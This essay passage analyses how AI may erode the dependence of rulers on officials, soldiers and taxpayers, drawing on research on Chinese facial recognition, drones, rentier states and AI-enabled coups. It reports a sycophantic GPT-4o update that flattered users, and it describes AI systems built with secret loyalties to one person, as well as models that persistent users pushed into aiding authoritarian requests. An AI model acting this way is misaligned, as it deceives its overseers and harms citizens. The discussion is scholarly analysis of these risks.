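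Lifland thinks making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead allows. He therefore thinks the United States should pause research soon to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that fails, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Chinese leaders would have little reason to rely on one company's voluntary delay, or on an executive order that a president can cancel. They could rely more on a statute that both parties in Congress had supported, if they could also check that American companies were obeying it.

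## Whether AI weakens the advantages of accountable government

Many of the proposed advantages of accountable government come from a ruler's dependence on other people. He needs officials to inform him, soldiers and police to carry out his orders, and workers to pay taxes. AI could make him less dependent on them by doing some of their work.

Researchers have measured AI's effects on censorship and policing. Their claims about taxes and coups are still mostly predictions, because no state has yet replaced enough of its people with AI to test them.

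### What data can tell an autocrat

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn a dictatorship's central control of information from its main handicap into its main advantage. Twentieth-century dictatorships collected more information than their officials could process. By using AI to analyze everyone's messages, a ruler might learn what his subjects think even if nobody dares to tell him.

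In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect AI to mislead dictators. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic tend to falsify it, and a model trained on false statistics will reproduce them. Farrell restates the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023).

The model's output can also make its own data worse. Suppose two districts have 100 protests each, and the police record only the ones they see. If 60 percent of patrols are in the first district, the records will show 60 protests there and 40 in the other. A system that moves patrols to wherever the records show more protests will widen the gap, and each month's data will seem to justify the move. This can happen in a democracy too, but there journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose the mistake.

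Farrell describes the essay's arguments as plausible rather than proven. The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested a similar argument, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's model that scores posts for political sensitivity. After decades of censorship, people avoid saying what they think, so the posts contain few examples of the language a censor would need to recognise in a crisis. Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China does not censor, improved it significantly. Yang concludes in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression leaves less useful information for training AI.

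The handicap may be smaller for today's large language models, because their training data come from many countries and probably include much of what censors keep off Weibo. But foreign posts still don't show what people inside China privately think now.

Yang and Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that autocracies benefit from the open data of democracies, while models in democracies absorb text that autocracies have censored or planted. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers added articles coordinated by the Chinese state to an open-weight model's training data. In answer to a question in Chinese, the model called China an autocracy before the change and a democracy afterwards. Recently added text has an unusually strong influence on a model, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect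 of propaganda in ordinary training.

A leader considering war also needs to know the state of his own army. AI could help him more with this, since it can draw on satellite images and sensors on tanks instead of relying on generals who are afraid to report problems. But sensors show little about morale or the enemy's will to fight, and the clerks who keep maintenance records may also be afraid to report problems.

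Like human advisers, AI advisers can be too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. An elected leader who relied on such a model would have the same problem as an autocrat, but legislators and reporters would be freer to contradict him.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They matched reports of protests, demands and threats with local security agencies' contracts with facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

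Because places with more unrest buy more AI, comparing places with and without it would not show whether it works. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is beyond the control of the police. They identified the weather conditions that tend to bring unrest, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China.

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in these weather conditions raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. Similarly large stocks of both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the weather's effect by more than half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest, and AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies did not reduce the weather's effect.

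This is good evidence that facial recognition makes outbreaks of unrest less likely in conditions that favour them, but weaker evidence that it reduces unrest overall. In the model that combines AI with cameras, prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because they had bought the equipment in response to lasting grievances. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

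The study also found that the contracts helped companies innovate, so repression and innovation supported each other, at least in this industry. Within two years of a first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, including commercial products.

Yet recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). Dissent might have risen faster without the surveillance, so the rise does not contradict the local results.

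*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that false alarms will always limit predictive policing. In its example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people to find ten real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 people flagged is a real threat. If the police require stronger evidence, they will act against fewer innocent people but miss more real threats.

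A system that was 99.99 percent accurate would flag only about 100 innocent people, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in saying that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. Rulers may also tolerate false alarms. In the interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (Truex), the political scientist Jennifer Pan says that Chinese officials accept many of them to avoid missing a threat. She expects a backlash mainly when surveillance disrupts many people's daily lives, as it did under China's covid restrictions. Protests against them spread across the country in November 2022, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks.

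AI surveillance can identify a government's opponents, but somebody still has to arrest or shoot them, and that person may refuse. In an October 2026 *Journal of Democracy* article, Lian calls this AI's "last-mile problem". Iran used AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but the cameras did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

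AI may make the biggest difference in countries that are neither full democracies nor full autocracies. China spent decades building a surveillance network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and informers before it added AI. Carrozza and colleagues warn that weaker governments can now buy much of this capacity ready-made, and they list Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested buyers. All three hold elections, so how their governments use the equipment will depend largely on whether courts and legislatures can limit them.

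### Wars with fewer soldiers at risk

If drones and robots replace soldiers, a leader can lose a war without many of his own people dying. In the earlier calculation, an elected leader with an 80 percent chance of losing office after a defeat would go to war only if his chance of winning was at least 65 percent. If machines halved his cost of fighting and cut his chance of removal to 20 percent, he would need only a 32 percent chance of winning.

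The autocrat who risked death after a defeat also required a 65 percent chance of winning. If the officers who might kill him care about the defeat itself and not about casualties, halving his cost of fighting lowers this only to 63 percent. On these invented numbers, automation makes a democracy much less cautious but hardly affects the autocracy.

Experiments give some support to the idea that voters care less about risk to machines than to soldiers. In 2016 Michael Horowitz reported that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American forces. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), found that the effect of drones on Americans' support for military action varied with the circumstances. Both studies used hypothetical cases, and people who approve of a weapon may not approve of a war.

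Machines may also make confrontations easier to stop. In war games whose results Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, national security professionals responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones could therefore lead to more small confrontations without a matching increase in large wars.

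How much machines reduce a country's casualties also depends on the enemy. Few American service members died in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, but Russia and Ukraine have both suffered enormous losses while using huge numbers of drones. Machines protect a country's soldiers best when the enemy cannot reach the soldiers, but an enemy that can still reach the country's cities may attack those instead, which would give voters a new reason for caution.

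### Taxes, labour and consent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that elections are only one reason governments serve their citizens. Governments also need people's work, taxes and military service. This need gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, even in some autocracies. The paper argues that investment in education and the rule of law helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later.

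If AI does most of the work, citizens lose this leverage. Suppose workers produce 60 of a country's output of 100 and threaten a strike that would cut their production by a quarter. The strike would reduce output by 15, so a ruler would meet their demands if doing so cost only 10. If AI takes over enough work that workers produce only 20, the same strike would reduce output by 5, and the ruler could refuse. The workers would have lost power even though nobody had changed the constitution or rigged an election.

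The English Parliament gained power after 1688 partly because the crown came to depend on Parliament for most of its income. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would have to bargain with those companies more than with wage earners. The United States is far from that point. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate income taxes about a tenth.

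Kulveit and colleagues expect international rivalry to push states towards this outcome. A country that keeps human soldiers and administrators may fall behind one that replaces them with AI, so even a democracy that sees the danger has a reason to automate.

They compare such a future with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxes. The evidence from these states is mixed. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to strengthen autocracy. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to harm democracy in the 1970s, when governments took a larger share of oil income from foreign companies.

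*When Capital Buys Intelligence* contrasts Norway, which spends its oil wealth on public services, with Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil wealth reaches ordinary people. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, while Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when its oil boom began in the 1990s. The contrast suggests that accountable government can survive a windfall if it is well established beforehand. But Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and police, so its example does not show what would happen if a state could do without them.

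In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out organised resistance. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using their AI profits to influence politics, but no feedback that slows it down. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, so serious conflict could begin before the technology is ready.

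Workers can resist while the state still needs them, which is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that they would win. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also help governments predict and stop protests, and the Chinese evidence on facial recognition gives this some support.

### Orders that need fewer people

Even a powerful leader has to rely on people who may refuse an illegal order. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag legislators out. The troops hesitated, and within three hours 190 legislators entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. The legislature had the legal power to stop Yoon, but it could use it only because soldiers did not clear the building.

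In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law.
- Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would remain hidden after the army or government adopted them.
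- A few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If it needs 20 commanders and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If it needs only three, the chance is 73 percent. This calculation assumes that officers decide independently, but real officers watch one another and often join the side that seems to be winning.

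Copies of an AI model are even less independent. If one copy will carry out an illegal order, the others probably will too, but if developers have reliably trained the model to refuse, an entire automated force would refuse. An army's loyalty could then depend on a few design decisions. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI systems in government to follow the law, independent experts to check them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable systems. Current safeguards are imperfect. In tests by Andy Hall, which Truex mentions, persistent users could eventually get AI models to help with authoritarian requests.

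Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument is a forecast. The closest evidence comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. These departments still depend on many people, but on fewer patrol officers than before.

Automation could also reduce an autocrat's need to coup-proof his army, a practice that weakens it. A ruler who trusted his machines to obey could let his forces train and communicate freely. But the engineers who maintained the machines might become as dangerous to him as generals are now. If he responded by splitting control of the machines between rival agencies, his forces would again have trouble working together.

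### Faster crises and faster scrutiny

Some writers expect AI to favour governments that can act without others' approval. The American Mind's *How America Can Get the Edge in AI*, a 2025 opinion article, argues that China can align its policies to support AI, while divided authority and legal limits hold back the use of AI in the United States. The article treats central direction as an advantage without considering how often it is wrong.

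The argument is more persuasive for crises that last only minutes. A legislature has no time to debate the response to an incoming missile, and the American president can already order a nuclear launch without anyone's approval. But a pause can be valuable even then. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

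*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI could either increase the risk of nuclear escalation or, because of its dangers, make leaders more careful about what they hand over to algorithms. There is little evidence so far about which is more likely.

For slower decisions, AI could speed up scrutiny as well as events. In the earlier example of deliberation, each week of delay added a loss of 6, and the best choice was to decide at once, with an expected loss of 30. If AI doubled the rate at which debate exposes mistakes, the best choice would be to wait about 1.7 weeks, and the expected loss would fall to about 25. But if AI also doubled the loss from delay to 12 a week, deciding at once would again be best. A legislature's debate therefore becomes more useful only if AI speeds up scrutiny by more than it increases the loss from waiting.

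Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* predicts that citizens and governments will keep adapting to each other's use of AI, so any advantage will probably be temporary. By one estimate, people used AI to help write a fifth of the public comments sent to the American consumer finance regulator in 2025, and agencies are turning to AI to read such comments. The political scientist Molly Roberts suggested to Truex that citizens could use AI to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, a job that used to require an organisation.

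Faster analysis helps only when slow analysis is the problem. Congress spent six months on aid to Ukraine because its members were bargaining over the Mexican border, and AI would not have settled that dispute. Before the invasion of Iraq, an AI system with access only to the public version of the intelligence estimate would have repeated that version's errors more quickly.
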